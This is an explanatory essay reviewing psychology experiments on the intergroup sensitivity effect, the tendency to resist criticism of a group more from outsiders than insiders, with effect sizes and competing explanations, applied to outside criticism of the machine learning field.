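# The intergroup sensitivity effect and outside criticism of the machine learning field

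## What the effect is and how large it is

The intergroup sensitivity effect is the tendency to reject criticism of a group more when it comes from a non-member than when a member says the same thing. Matthew Hornsey, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and two colleagues described it in 2002 after asking Australians to read complaints about Australia. Psychologists have since looked for it among nationalities, religions, racial groups, universities and companies, and have mostly found it. One might reasonably suspect it in the machine learning field too, because so much criticism of that field comes from people outside it. The field here means the people who publish at the main machine learning conferences or build models in academic and company laboratories.

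A researcher with twenty conference papers might tell colleagues at a workshop that machine learning papers routinely claim more than their experiments support, and a newspaper journalist might make the same complaint, in the same words, in a column. Who makes the complaint doesn't affect whether it is true, but if the intergroup sensitivity effect holds for machine learning researchers, they will take it worse from the journalist.

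Psychologists call a group that a person belongs to an *ingroup* and any other group an *outgroup*. An insider critic criticises their ingroup, and an outsider critic criticises an outgroup. The workshop speaker is an insider critic and the columnist an outsider critic, though the columnist would be an insider when criticising newspapers. The effect is defined by comparing reactions to the two, so it would still be present if researchers disliked the complaint from both critics, as long as they disliked it more from the columnist.

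The effect is very hard to measure outside a laboratory. Journalists and researchers rarely say the same thing in the same words, and when they do, the researcher usually knows more about it, so colleagues could have good reasons for listening to the researcher and not the journalist. The experiments are designed to remove these differences.

### The Australian experiments

*It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002) reports three experiments. In one, Australians read a script of a person either criticising or praising Australia, then gave their reactions. The researchers attributed each version to either an Australian or someone from another country.

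Australian participants tolerated criticism of Australians surprisingly well from a fellow Australian but became defensive when a foreigner made it. Hornsey and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with university students as the group. In the remaining experiment, readers judged the insider's criticism more legitimate and constructive, and the team concluded that these judgements drive the effect, though other psychologists have since proposed rival explanations. Perceived constructiveness, which is how far listeners think the critic cares about the group and wants to help it, appears in nearly every later study.

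Because the Australian and the foreigner had the same script, a difference in reactions can't be explained by what they said or how well they argued. If the Australian had complained about the weather and the foreigner about racism, the difference might only show that Australians mind one complaint more than the other.

The critics' scripts differ slightly, though. In *The intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*, Liang, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) had the insider say "our workplace" and the outsider say "your workplace", and they note that this follows the 2002 procedure. The difference is hard to avoid, since an Australian who called Australians "they" would sound odd. But a pronoun also signals belonging, so these experiments vary the critic's label and the pronoun together.

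The praise condition rules out something else. Perhaps Australians simply think less of foreigners, or discount whatever they say. In that case a foreigner's praise should fare worse too. The quantity of interest is therefore a difference between two differences, where each term is an average rating:

(insider's criticism − outsider's criticism) − (insider's praise − outsider's praise)

If readers rate foreigners half a point lower whatever they say, both brackets equal 0.5 and the result is zero. Only a larger gap for criticism than for praise suggests sensitivity to criticism in particular. American data make general dislike seem even less likely to explain the whole effect. White, Bray, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States*, found the effect among African American, European American and Latinx students. They also unexpectedly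 found that European American participants responded more warmly to praise from someone of another race. A second study with non-students produced the same results.

The effect also does not seem to need a group with a history. By 2004 Hornsey had found it among Queenslanders, Muslims and university students (University of Queensland, 2004), who may have cared about those identities for years. *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect* (Tan, 2016), a master's thesis from the National University of Singapore, used artificial groups based on whether people overestimate or underestimate the number of dots on a screen. Participants in the ordinary comparison conditions still preferred the insider critic.

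### Putting a number on it

The effect is the difference between two averages. In the workplace experiments by Liang and colleagues, for example, online participants imagined working for a retail company called Sun Group, which had just bought a smaller one called Moon Group. In the scenario, a colleague named Alex says during a coffee break that the workplace culture is bad and that the leadership and physical environment could be better. Half the participants learned that Alex came from Sun Group, and the other half that Alex came from Moon Group.

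On a scale from 1 to 5, the average negative reaction to the criticism was 2.71 when Alex was from Sun Group and 3.49 when Alex was from Moon Group. To judge the size of this 0.78-point difference against how much people's ratings vary, psychologists divide it by a standard deviation, a measure of that spread, and call the result *d*. The standard deviation within each group of participants was about 1.1, so *d* was 0.71. For perceived constructiveness, the averages were 3.26 and 2.72, respectively, and *d* was 0.46.

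That experiment had 452 participants. In a follow-up with 587, which used the same Alex but added a reason for the takeover, *d* for negative reactions fell to 0.28. The team also disclosed an experiment it had left out of the paper, in which many people failed the comprehension check and the effects were not significant. The size of the effect can therefore differ by more than half between two runs of nearly the same scenario, which is a reason not to rely on any single small study.

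### From ratings to money

People can rate a comment as offensive without giving anything up. *Behavioral consequences of intergroup sensitivity* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2023) describes such ratings as weak and biased predictors of what people do. J. Lukas Thürmer of the University of Salzburg and Sean McCrea of the University of Wyoming have spent much of the past decade testing whether people will give something up to retaliate against an outside critic.

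Thürmer and McCrea (2018), in *Beyond motivated reasoning*, reported five experiments with 787 participants in total. Thürmer describes the set-up in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Americans took a hard quiz on European art, and Europeans took one on pop culture. They then read a comment, supposedly by an American or a European, calling Americans uncultured or Europeans antiquated. In one study, participants could give up some of their own money to withhold a cash bonus from the commenter, and they gave up more when the commenter was an outsider.

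This is *costly punishment*, which means giving up some of one's own reward to reduce the critic's. Participants in the 2018 series also excluded outsider critics from a pool of research subjects and rejected their offers in ultimatum bargaining, a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Thürmer and McCrea report in a later summary of the series that neutral comments did not lead to costly punishment.

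People also spend more time answering criticism when it comes from an outsider, which leaves less time for other tasks. Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre (2019), in *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, gave 118 University of Wyoming students a comment saying that Wyoming students lacked culture and diversity, which the researchers concede may be fair. The supposed writer was either a fellow student or a student at a rival university in Colorado. Participants had five minutes to answer the comment and solve as many anagrams as they could. On average, those answering the rival spent 129 seconds on their reply and solved 3.7 anagrams, compared with 90 seconds and 5.2 anagrams for those answering the fellow student.

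Participants answering the rival disagreed with the comment about as much as those answering the fellow student, but 21% of them attacked the commenter personally, compared with 3% of those answering the fellow student. On this evidence, the source of the criticism changed how people treated the critic but had little effect on whether they thought the critic was right. In a second experiment, however, German students also agreed less with the outsider. The extra time spent answering the outsider shrank when students had more to lose by replying. When each solved anagram earned a ticket for a US$30 gift card, they spent only about nine seconds longer on the outsider, a difference well within chance.

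Most of these samples were small by current standards. When a study has few participants, only a large observed difference reaches statistical significance, so published results tend to overstate the true effect. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, say that the classic studies were largely underpowered, meaning too small to detect the effect reliably. They therefore ran a registered report, a study whose plan peer reviewers assess and accept before anyone collects data. This leaves little room for picking the flattering outcome afterwards. McCrea, Erion and Thürmer (2021), in *Why punish critical outgroup commenters?*, presented another registered report. The two reports had 2,287 participants in total, and both confirmed the effect.

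The 2021 experiment also found a *bystander effect*, in which people outside the criticised group also preferred insider critics. This effect was larger than the one among members, in both ratings and behaviour, although the researchers had expected only members to pay to punish an outsider. Earlier work had found the same preference in ratings. *Rules of engagement* (Adelman and Verkuyten, 2020) describes how British participants preferred Australians who criticised Australia to Americans, Canadians or New Zealanders who did so.

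The findings on costly punishment described here call for caution because the same two psychologists were involved in every study. The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists only one replication of Thürmer and McCrea's 2018 paper, a successful one that was their own 2021 experiment.

### Canada, China and Japan

Researchers had run nearly all of these studies in Australia, the United States and Europe, home to about a tenth of the world's people. Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, used the same design in three other countries, and their study is the best single source on the size of the effect. Outside reviewers approved the plan before a survey company collected the data in March 2023. The final sample had 2,207 people: 666 in Canada, 786 in China and 755 in Japan.

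Each participant read four comments, supposedly by people who had taken part in an earlier study about international teamwork. Two comments criticised the participant's own country and two criticised another country. In each pair, one comment was attributed to a citizen of the criticised country and the other to a citizen of a different country. For example, a Canadian might read criticism of Canadians from a Canadian and a Japanese commenter, then criticism of the Chinese from a Chinese and a Japanese commenter. The software shuffled which text went with which commenter, so that over the whole sample every text appeared with every kind of commenter.

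*Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2025) prints the comments in full. One calls the people of the country stubborn and impossible to argue with, another calls them dim-witted and easily tricked, a third calls them cheats without honour, and the last calls them rude, lazy and convinced of their own superiority. Each comment is 62–64 words long, appears under the commenter's national flag, and uses "we" if the commenter is an insider or "they" if the commenter is an outsider.

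Switching the pronoun between "we" and "they" is a bigger confound here than it was in the Australian scripts. One commenter claims to be ashamed at "how dumb we are". The remark is rueful when a compatriot makes it, but it becomes a sneer when a foreigner says "they" instead, because people are not usually ashamed of other countries' citizens. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from this change in meaning rather than from the commenter's nationality.

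After each comment, participants filled in four sets of ratings on seven-point scales:

- how constructive the comment was (including whether the writer cared about the country)
- how threatening it was
- what they thought of the commenter
- how angry they were with the commenter

Participants then decided how many tickets, from 0 to 12, the commenter should get in a draw for a prize of C$70 or the rough equivalent. They received 5 tickets themselves, plus half as many as they gave the commenter, so they lost half a ticket for each one they withheld.

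Punishing a commenter cost participants very little money. Each country had one winning ticket, worth C$70 in Canada, and the Canadians in the final sample held at least 20 tickets each over the four comments, or more than 13,000 in total. A ticket was therefore worth about half a cent at most, and the harshest possible punishment of one commenter cost a participant around three cents. It may have felt like more, because participants probably didn't know how many tickets were in the draw. Still, the result shows that people will give up a small amount to punish an outsider, but doesn't show whether they would give up a large one.

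The table gives the values of *d* that Thürmer and colleagues found. Each is the average difference between a person's two responses, divided by the standard deviation of those differences across people. Larger values mean that people responded more negatively to the outsider, and an asterisk marks a value that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| | Canada | China | Japan | All three |
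|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criticism of the reader's own country** | | | | |
| Constructiveness | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Threat | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| View of the commenter | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Anger | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Tickets awarded | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| **Criticism of another country** | | | | |
| Constructiveness | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Threat | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
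| View of the commenter | 0.32 | 0.06* | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Anger | 0.28 | 0.03* | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Tickets awarded | 0.26 | 0.02* | 0.20 | 0.15 |

When the target of criticism was the reader's own country, outsiders did worse than insiders on all five measures in all three countries. The gap was largest in China and did not differ reliably between Canada and Japan.

The lower half of the table shows the bystander results. In Canada and Japan, every bystander value is higher than the matching value for the reader's own country, as in the 2021 experiment. Because the design had no praise condition, a dislike of foreigners might explain why readers preferred critics from their own country. But it cannot explain why a Canadian reader prefers a Chinese critic of China to a Japanese one, since both are foreigners to the Canadian.

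China is the one partial exception. Chinese bystanders rated outsiders' criticism of another country as less constructive and more threatening, but they did not think worse of the outsider, feel angrier or award fewer lottery tickets. According to the paper's abstract, the bystander effect appeared only in Canada and Japan. That is right about anger, punishment and the view of the commenter, but too strong about constructiveness and threat. A programming error also showed Chinese participants the bonus in cents instead of lottery tickets in three of the four rounds. Analyzing the remaining round alone gave consistent results, and the anger ratings, which the error did not affect, also showed no bystander effect.

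### What a *d* of 0.32 means

The headline figure for constructiveness comes straight out of the test statistic. When each person rates both critics, the statistic *t* is the average difference divided by its standard error, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of people. Dividing *t* by that square root therefore leaves the average difference in units of its own standard deviation:

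*d* = 14.90 / √2207 = 14.90 / 46.98 ≈ 0.32

If the differences follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 62% of people rate the insider as more constructive and 38% the outsider. With no effect, the split would be 50–50. The same calculation for the lottery tickets, where *d* is 0.20, gives about 58%.

These percentages illustrate the size of the effect, but they are easy to over-read. The 62% figure reflects a modest average preference for insiders, with a lot of overlap between the ratings of insiders and outsiders. It doesn't mean that 62% of people are biased against outsiders. Real ratings contain ties, and each person read one text from the insider and a different text from the outsider, so some people preferred the insider only because they found that text less offensive. The commenter's group accounted for about 2% of the variation in constructiveness ratings, about 1% for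 threat, anger and the view of the commenter, and less than 1% for tickets. The country the comment attacked accounted for 9% of the variation in anger.

Of the five measures, constructiveness probably exaggerates the effect the most. One of its three questions asks whether the commenter cares about the country, and even someone who isn't defensive would guess that a Canadian cares more about Canada than a Japanese person does. The tickets don't have that problem, and they show a smaller effect.

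Older studies report much bigger numbers. Thürmer and McCrea put the usual range for ratings at 0.63 to about 1.0, and the experiment with German students in *Motivated Collective Defensiveness* reached 1.38 for constructiveness. It is tempting to line these up against 0.32 and conclude that the effect has shrunk by half or more. But the numbers do not all measure the same thing. In the German experiment each student saw only one critic, so the standard deviation in *d* is the spread of ratings between people. In the three-country study it is the spread of each person's *difference* between two ratings. (Thürmer and McCrea do not say which kind lies behind their range, though experiments with one critic per reader are common in this literature.)

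The two are related. If both sets of ratings have the same standard deviation, and *r* is the correlation between a person's rating of the insider and the same person's rating of the outsider, then

*d* between people = *d* within people × √(2(1 − *r*))

If some people are generous to everyone and others harsh to everyone, *r* is high, and the within-person figure makes the effect look larger. At *r* = 0.8, a value of 0.32 corresponds to only 0.20 on the older scale. At *r* = 0.5 the two scales agree. At *r* = 0, where a person's two ratings are uncorrelated, 0.32 becomes 0.45. That is about as high as the conversion can plausibly go, since it would be odd if people who are harsh on one critic tended to be kind to the other, and it is still well short of 0.63. The choice of standard deviation therefore complicates the comparison but cannot account for the whole gap.

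The rest of the difference must have other possible causes. Small early studies probably overstated the effect. People who see an insider and an outsider within a few minutes may notice the comparison and even out their ratings. The insults in the three-country study were also so crude that few readers can have found them constructive from anybody, which leaves less room for a gap between insiders and outsiders than a fair comment about provincial students does. On the other hand, the software removed people who repeatedly got the commenter's or the target's nationality wrong, which would make the measured effect larger than it is among casual readers of real criticism, who often do not notice who wrote it. For behaviour the old and new figures are much closer, at 0.27 in the 2018 experiments and 0.20 in the three-country study. A fifth to a third of a standard deviation is a reasonable working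 figure for harsh criticism of a nationality, but applying it to careful criticism of a profession is a guess.

### The groups in the machine learning case

None of these experiments used machine learning researchers as readers, and no experiment appears to have shown them identical criticisms from insiders and outsiders. There is, however, a long public record of complaints about the field and the answers they got. Machine learning researchers are the listeners in that record, and often the critics too. The outsiders include journalists and the rationalists, the community around the forum LessWrong, which has argued for many years that AI could cause a catastrophe. Many of the community's writers have no machine learning publications.

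AI ethicists, who study bias, labour, accountability and other social harms of AI, are harder to classify as insiders or outsiders, because some of them are also machine learning researchers. The merger experiments suggest that partial membership may not protect a critic. Participants rated how far they saw Alex as a member of their own organisation, and the average was 4.15 out of 5 when Alex came from Moon Group and 4.50 when Alex came from Sun Group. The difference was small, but participants responded clearly worse to the Alex from Moon Group.

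## Why outsiders are resisted: motives, expertise or a rule about who may criticise

A machine learning researcher might resent a newspaper column about exaggerated results for several reasons. The researcher may suspect that the journalist dislikes the field and wants to hurt it, and may also doubt that someone who has never trained a model can tell which results are exaggerated. Or the researcher may accept that the journalist is sincere and right, but still think that only the field's own members should point out its faults.

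Psychologists have tested all three explanations, mostly with national groups. Which one is correct matters in practice to an outside critic. A journalist who lacks expertise can study the field, but studying won't ease suspicion about motives, and neither knowledge nor goodwill will satisfy listeners who believe people should criticise only their own group.

Many psychologists also explain this resistance as group defence. People like to think well of the groups they belong to, so they treat outside criticism as an attack and resist it. This explanation fits well with suspicion about motives, but unlike the other explanations, it predicts that people outside the criticised group won't mind who the critic is, because they have nothing to defend.

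| What listeners do | An outsider who knows the group well | Readers outside the criticised group |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt the outsider's motives | Meets the same resistance | Prefer insiders, if they share the doubt |
| Doubt the outsider's knowledge | Meets less resistance | Prefer insiders, unless the outsider knows as much |
| Follow a rule against criticising other groups | Meets the same resistance | Prefer insiders |
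| Defend their own group | Meets the same resistance | Have no preference |

In a December 2025 paper on their three-country data, Thürmer and McCrea list broken conversational norms, group defence and judgements of intent as the explanations that existing research supports. They don't list critics' lack of knowledge, probably because of experiments that Hornsey published in 2004.

### Foreigners who know Australia well

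Readers in the 2002 experiments could reasonably assume that the Australian critic knew Australia better than the foreigner did. In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, Hornsey and Imani (2004) therefore varied how much experience of Australia the foreigner had.

According to *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can*, a 2004 University of Queensland press statement about the research, participants read an interview transcript in which the speaker called Australians intolerant of Asians, racist towards Aboriginal people and uncultured. When the researchers attributed the interview to an Australian, most participants agreed with it and 5% strongly disagreed. When they attributed it to an English person, half strongly disagreed and few agreed.

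If opinions about both critics follow bell curves of the same width, the gap between 5% and 50% is a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations of individual opinion, several times what the three-country study found. The press statement gives no sample size, so the percentages are better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

Foreign critics who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness as those who had never been there. Participants' beliefs about whether the critic meant to be constructive, rather than their beliefs about the critic's experience, statistically explained the difference in defensiveness toward Australian and foreign critics.

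In Hornsey and Imani's third experiment, experience of Australia didn't help foreign critics, but a lack of it could hurt Australian ones. Perhaps an Australian with little experience of Australia seems barely Australian, and so loses the benefit of the doubt about motives. Or perhaps listeners consider what a critic knows only once they have decided that the critic means well, and they never decide that about a foreigner. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

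Tan describes group membership as a cue that listeners use to guess a critic's intentions when they know little else. The cue makes some sense. Australians have to live with Australia's faults, so they have some reason to want them fixed, whereas a foreigner who lists those faults might just enjoy doing so. But a foreigner who has chosen to spend years in the country might well have grown fond of it, and participants apparently didn't judge such people any more favourably for that.

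### Whether a good argument helps

Arguing well may not help an outsider overcome suspicion. Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013), in *Shooting the messenger*, compared four models of how argument quality might change the intergroup sensitivity effect. They found that quality changed how people responded to insiders but not to outsiders.

If that is right, the gap between reactions to insiders and outsiders is widest when the argument is strong, because a strong argument improves reactions to the insider but not to the outsider. With a weak argument, people may react to the two critics in nearly the same way.

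The result also counts against the expertise explanation. A careful argument is evidence that the critic knows the subject, so it should reassure listeners who worried only about ignorance. It gives much less reason for reassurance to listeners who suspect malice or think the critic has no right to comment.

Esposo and colleagues come to the "somewhat depressing conclusion" that listeners will probably reject outsiders whether or not they are right. That goes a little far for a single study, because the finding that good arguments didn't help outsiders is a null result, and researchers can easily miss a modest benefit. It would be safer to expect good arguments to help outsiders less than they help insiders, rather than not at all.

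### Asking people whom nobody is criticising

Researchers can test whether listeners follow a general rule by asking people who have no stake in the criticism. Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006) found in *Reactions to internal and external criticism of outgroups* that British participants preferred Australian critics of Australia to foreign ones.

Sutton and colleagues also looked at the reasons for this preference and found, as in the Australian research, that participants responded to the critic's perceived motives and not to the critic's experience of the group. When they asked about the rule directly in their last study, people generally agreed that it is more acceptable to criticise one's own group than someone else's.

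These results are hard to explain as group defence, since British readers have no Australian pride to protect. But they don't show whether readers were applying the rule or suspecting the critic's motives, because a British reader can find an American's remarks about Australians spiteful as easily as an Australian can. People might also endorse the rule in the abstract and drop it when their own group is involved. *Rules of engagement*, by Levi Adelman and Maykel Verkuyten of Utrecht University, reports that an earlier attempt to check this had mixed results, and presents studies designed to test it better.

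### Posters in Gouda

Adelman and Verkuyten ran three studies, with 808, 404 and 369 ethnic Dutch participants, during a bitter Dutch debate about refugees. Participants read a newspaper-style story about a man in Gouda who had put up a poster reading either "The Dutch are the problem" or "Refugees are the problem". He was named either Johan Kok, a typical Dutch name, or Yusuf Hamdi, a Middle Eastern one. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with him, whether others should tolerate the poster and whether he should take it down.

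Readers who simply favour their own group should prefer Johan whichever poster he puts up. Readers who follow the rule about who may criticise should prefer Johan when the poster blames the Dutch and Yusuf when it blames refugees, even though preferring Yusuf means siding against a fellow Dutchman.

The table gives average agreement in the first and third studies. In the third, the researchers described the Middle Eastern critic as a former refugee.

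| | Blames the Dutch | Blames refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch critic, first study | 3.75 | 2.96 |
| Middle Eastern critic, first study | 2.92 | 3.21 |
| Dutch critic, third study | 3.47 | 2.98 |
| Former refugee, third study | 2.75 | 3.35 |

Each man did better when he blamed his own group, although for Yusuf the difference in the first study was only marginally significant. Across both men, agreement in that study averaged 3.48 for critics of their own group and 2.94 for critics of the other group (*d* = 0.36, based on the spread of ratings between people). It made no difference whether the poster hung in the man's own window or in a community centre.

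Favouritism did not disappear, and the averages allow a rough estimate of its size. Suppose that readers add together a preference *r* for people who criticise their own group and a preference *f* for fellow Dutch people. When the target is the Dutch, both preferences help Johan, so he should lead by *r* + *f*. When the target is refugees, *r* helps Yusuf and *f* helps Johan, so Yusuf should lead by *r* − *f*. The actual leads in the first study were 0.83 and 0.25, so

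*r* = (0.83 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.54

*f* = (0.83 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.29

The same calculation for the third study gives about 0.55 for the preference for self-criticism and 0.18 for plain favouritism. The preference for self-criticism was therefore two or three times as large as plain favouritism. In the first study, the favouritism came from conservative participants, while liberals treated the two men alike.

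The second study gave weaker results, with a *d* of 0.26 for agreement. When Adelman and Verkuyten looked at each man separately, only Yusuf was received significantly better when he blamed his own group. They suspected that participants didn't really see Yusuf as belonging with refugees, because in the first two studies they had described him as born, raised and employed in the Netherlands. Describing him as a former refugee raised *d* to 0.35 for agreement and 0.46 for tolerating the poster.

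Adelman and Verkuyten consider another explanation, that people often dislike seeing a strong group criticise a weak one, as when a Dutchman blames refugees. Combined with ordinary favouritism towards Johan when the target is the Dutch, this dislike could produce the whole pattern without any rule about criticising one's own group. Adelman and Verkuyten reply that participants did not protect refugees from a critic who was himself a refugee. That doesn't settle the question, because a refugee who criticises refugees is hardly a case of the strong attacking the weak. The British studies are better evidence against this explanation, because few people think Australians need protecting from Canadians or New Zealanders, and British readers had no obvious favourite among the critics.

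### What the mediation analysis can show

In the second and third studies, participants also judged how positively the man was contributing to the debate and how well informed he was about refugees. They rated him higher on both when he was criticising his own group. Adelman and Verkuyten then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor.

The calculation for the second study has two steps. First, criticising the other group instead of one's own lowered constructiveness by 0.58 points and expertise by 0.40. Second, agreement rose by 0.38 points for each extra point of constructiveness and by 0.46 for each extra point of expertise, holding the other judgement and the type of critic fixed. Multiplying the steps gives the amount that passes through each judgement:

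constructiveness: −0.58 × 0.38 ≈ −0.22

expertise: −0.40 × 0.46 ≈ −0.18 (−0.19 before rounding the inputs)

The total effect on agreement was −0.40, so almost nothing is left:

−0.40 = −0.22 − 0.19 + 0.01

In the third study the total was −0.53, with −0.28 passing through constructiveness, −0.18 through expertise and −0.07 left over.

The estimates are too imprecise to conclude that judgements of constructiveness and expertise explain the entire effect, about half each. In the second study, the 95% confidence interval for the unexplained part of the effect runs from about −0.22 to 0.23, so a direct effect half as large as the total is still possible. The intervals for constructiveness and expertise also overlap almost completely, so there is no basis for ranking them.

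A larger sample would make the estimates more precise but would not settle causation. Adelman and Verkuyten randomly assigned the critic and the target, so these caused the difference in agreement, but they did not randomly assign what participants thought of the critic. People who agree with a poster tend to call it a positive contribution and its owner well informed, so agreement could produce these judgements rather than result from them. Participants answered the questions about constructiveness and expertise before saying whether they agreed, but they had already read the poster and could have made up their minds.

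A general feeling about the critic could also produce these numbers. Suppose that breaking the rule annoys readers, and that annoyance lowers their ratings of constructiveness, expertise and agreement equally. Suppose too that, among readers of the same type of critic, half of the variation in each rating comes from annoyance and half is unrelated noise. Constructiveness and expertise have no influence on agreement in this example. A mediation analysis would still find that agreement rises by a third of a point for each one-point rise in either rating, with the other held constant. It would attribute two-thirds of the effect to the two ratings together, or nearly all of it with less noise. The Dutch mediation results are therefore compatible with the motive explanation, the expertise explanation and the rule.

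They are also a poor test of the motive explanation. Perceived constructiveness normally concerns whether the critic cares about the group, but the Dutch question was about what the critic contributed to the debate, as Adelman and Verkuyten acknowledge. As a check on the set-up, participants also guessed how the man felt about refugees, and these answers are more useful. Higher numbers meant warmer feelings. When the poster blamed refugees, the average guess in the second study was 2.04 for Johan and 2.85 for Yusuf. In the third study, it was 2.44 for the Dutch critic and 3.30 for the former refugee. Participants therefore read more hostility into the same four words when an outsider displayed them, and this time random assignment does support a causal claim.

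### Whether experience counts after all

Perceived expertise appeared to account for nearly half of the Dutch effect, but experience accounted for none of the effect in Australia or among the British readers. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested expertise differently. Hornsey and Imani varied the foreigner's experience and measured how responses changed, whereas Adelman and Verkuyten asked participants how informed the critic seemed. The experiment is better evidence about cause, and participants' impressions may partly reflect whether they liked the critic.

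The two teams also asked about different things. Someone can live in a country for years and know little about a given political issue, but a former refugee probably does know more about refugees than a randomly chosen Dutchman. Participants could have been using ordinary good sense when they rated the former refugee as more knowledgeable (3.61 against 2.98) in the case where the poster blamed refugees.

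The first Dutch study nearly repeats the Australian result. Yusuf had lived in the Netherlands all his life, so he knew the Dutch at least as well as any long-term foreign resident knows Australia. When Yusuf blamed the Dutch, participants still agreed with him much less than with Johan.

Experience may still help an outsider. The Australian finding is another null result, and a small benefit could have gone undetected. The criticisms also needed little expertise. Anyone can form a view on whether Australians are uncultured, but judging whether a machine learning experiment supports its conclusion takes training, so researchers could have better reason to ask what a critic of their experiments knows.

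### How far people are defending their group

Thürmer and McCrea began their registered report expecting group defence to motivate costly punishment. But the effect was larger among bystanders, whose own group was not being criticised, than among members of the criticised group. This persuaded them that the data better supported a norm about who may criticise.

In the other registered report, with more than 800 participants, McCrea and colleagues also found a larger effect among bystanders. But their participants reacted more negatively when their own group was the target, whether the critic was an insider or an outsider. So two carefully planned experiments by overlapping teams found opposite results on whether people mind criticism of their own group more than criticism of others.

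A rule about who may criticise explains why bystanders care who the critic is, but not why they should care more than members do. Members may dislike any criticism of their group so much that their reactions to insiders and outsiders have less room to differ. That would fit the experiment by McCrea and colleagues, but not the one by Thürmer and McCrea.

McCrea and colleagues also tested whether people punish outsiders to teach them a lesson. If so, they should stop when the commenter will never find out. People punished outsiders anyway, and the team concluded that they were taking revenge. This result doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because people might want revenge on someone who has broken a rule or on someone who seems malicious.

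If members resist outsiders to defend their group, those who identify with it most strongly should react most. Small studies have sometimes found this. In one experiment in *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, Thürmer and colleagues asked 123 University of Wyoming students how important being a student there was to them. Students who replied to the outsider tended to solve fewer anagrams than those who replied to the insider, but only if their identification was moderate or high. The time they spent on their replies, the more direct measure of defending the university, showed no such pattern.

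Large studies have mostly found no evidence that identification with the group changes the size of the effect. Thürmer and colleagues tested this for national identification in the three-country study and found no significant interaction on any measure. On some measures the effect was significant only above a certain level of identification, but that level was very low (1.76 on a scale from 1 to 7 for lottery tickets). Estimates so near the end of a scale are usually too imprecise to show that people there behave differently. Identification made no difference in the Dutch studies either, but these were a weak test because few participants identified weakly with being Dutch. The average score for feeling Dutch was about 8.5 out of 10.

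The best evidence for group defence comes from the last two experiments in *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*. Thürmer and colleagues had some participants first affirm their group by praising it for something unrelated to the criticism. Those participants didn't put replying to the outsider ahead of their own work. A rule about who may criticise doesn't predict this, because praising the group doesn't change whether the outsider broke the rule. Group defence also fits the Chinese participants in the three-country study, who punished outsiders only for criticising China. It is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because so many bystanders show the effect.

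### Motives and the rule

Doubt about the critic's motives is the best-supported explanation. It accounted for the effect in both the Australian and the British studies, whereas the critic's experience did not, and the Dutch participants inferred more hostility from an outsider's poster than from an insider's identical one. In experiments that avoid the problem with mediation, Hornsey and others also varied how attached an insider seemed to the group, and insiders who seemed barely attached lost their advantage over outsiders.

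There is also good evidence for the rule, since people say they believe in it and bystanders act as if they do. It is less clear that the rule by itself makes people resist outside critics. If it did, people who believe in it more firmly should show a larger effect. Thürmer and colleagues asked participants in Canada, China and Japan how appropriate it is to criticise groups one doesn't belong to. Their answers were unrelated to how they reacted to criticism of their own country.

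For criticism of other countries, the effect on anger and lottery tickets did depend on people's answers, and was significant only among those with low or moderate scores. If a high score means that someone finds outside criticism acceptable, as the wording of the question suggests, this result supports the explanation that people are following a rule. But Thürmer and colleagues call the scale "norm endorsement", which suggests that a high score means support for the rule, and in that case the result would be evidence against that explanation. Either way, the analysis was exploratory.

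The motive explanation and the rule may be compatible. Sutton and colleagues argue that the rule exists because people expect self-criticism to come from caring about the group and outside criticism to be an attack. If so, people who have often seen outsiders criticise out of spite learn to disapprove of outside criticism in general, without working out what a particular critic wants. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need an outsider whose goodwill nobody doubts. If listeners accepted that critic as readily as an insider, the rule would have no effect beyond that of doubts about a critic's motives.

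## When insiders also meet resistance

If people accept criticism from insiders mainly because they assume insiders mean well, they should receive criticism from an insider whose goodwill is in doubt no better than criticism from an outsider. This is easier to test than how people respond to an outsider nobody suspects, because a sentence or two can make an insider look suspect. Researchers have made the critic seem detached from the group, let outsiders overhear the criticism, or reminded listeners that the group is under attack. In some of these experiments, insiders lost their whole advantage over outsiders.

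### Half-hearted members

In experiments by Hornsey, Trembath and Gunthorpe, insiders who were barely attached to the group lost their advantage as critics. They described the critic as having a weak connection to the group, according to the summary in *Rules of engagement*. The title of their 2004 paper, *You can criticise because you care*, gives their explanation.

Outside the laboratory, listeners have to guess a critic's loyalties, partly from the criticism itself. In *The password is praise*, Rabinovich, Morton and colleagues (2013) gave 116 British adults a made-up, unsigned newspaper article that said Britain was doing either well or badly on the environment. Participants rated how likely the writer was to be British from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a British and a foreign writer were equally likely. The average was 5.29 for the favourable article and 4.18 for the unfavourable one,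 a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations of individual ratings. So readers leaned towards thinking that a writer who praised Britain was British, but had no clear view about one who criticised it.

In a second experiment, 98 psychology students read a forum post about their course by a psychology student from another university who had spent a term at theirs. They saw the writer as a more typical member of their group when the post praised the course than when it criticised it. Someone on the edge of a group may therefore lose some standing as a member just by criticising it. It is less clear whether this also happens to well-known members, because the critics in these experiments were either anonymous or hard to classify as insiders or outsiders.

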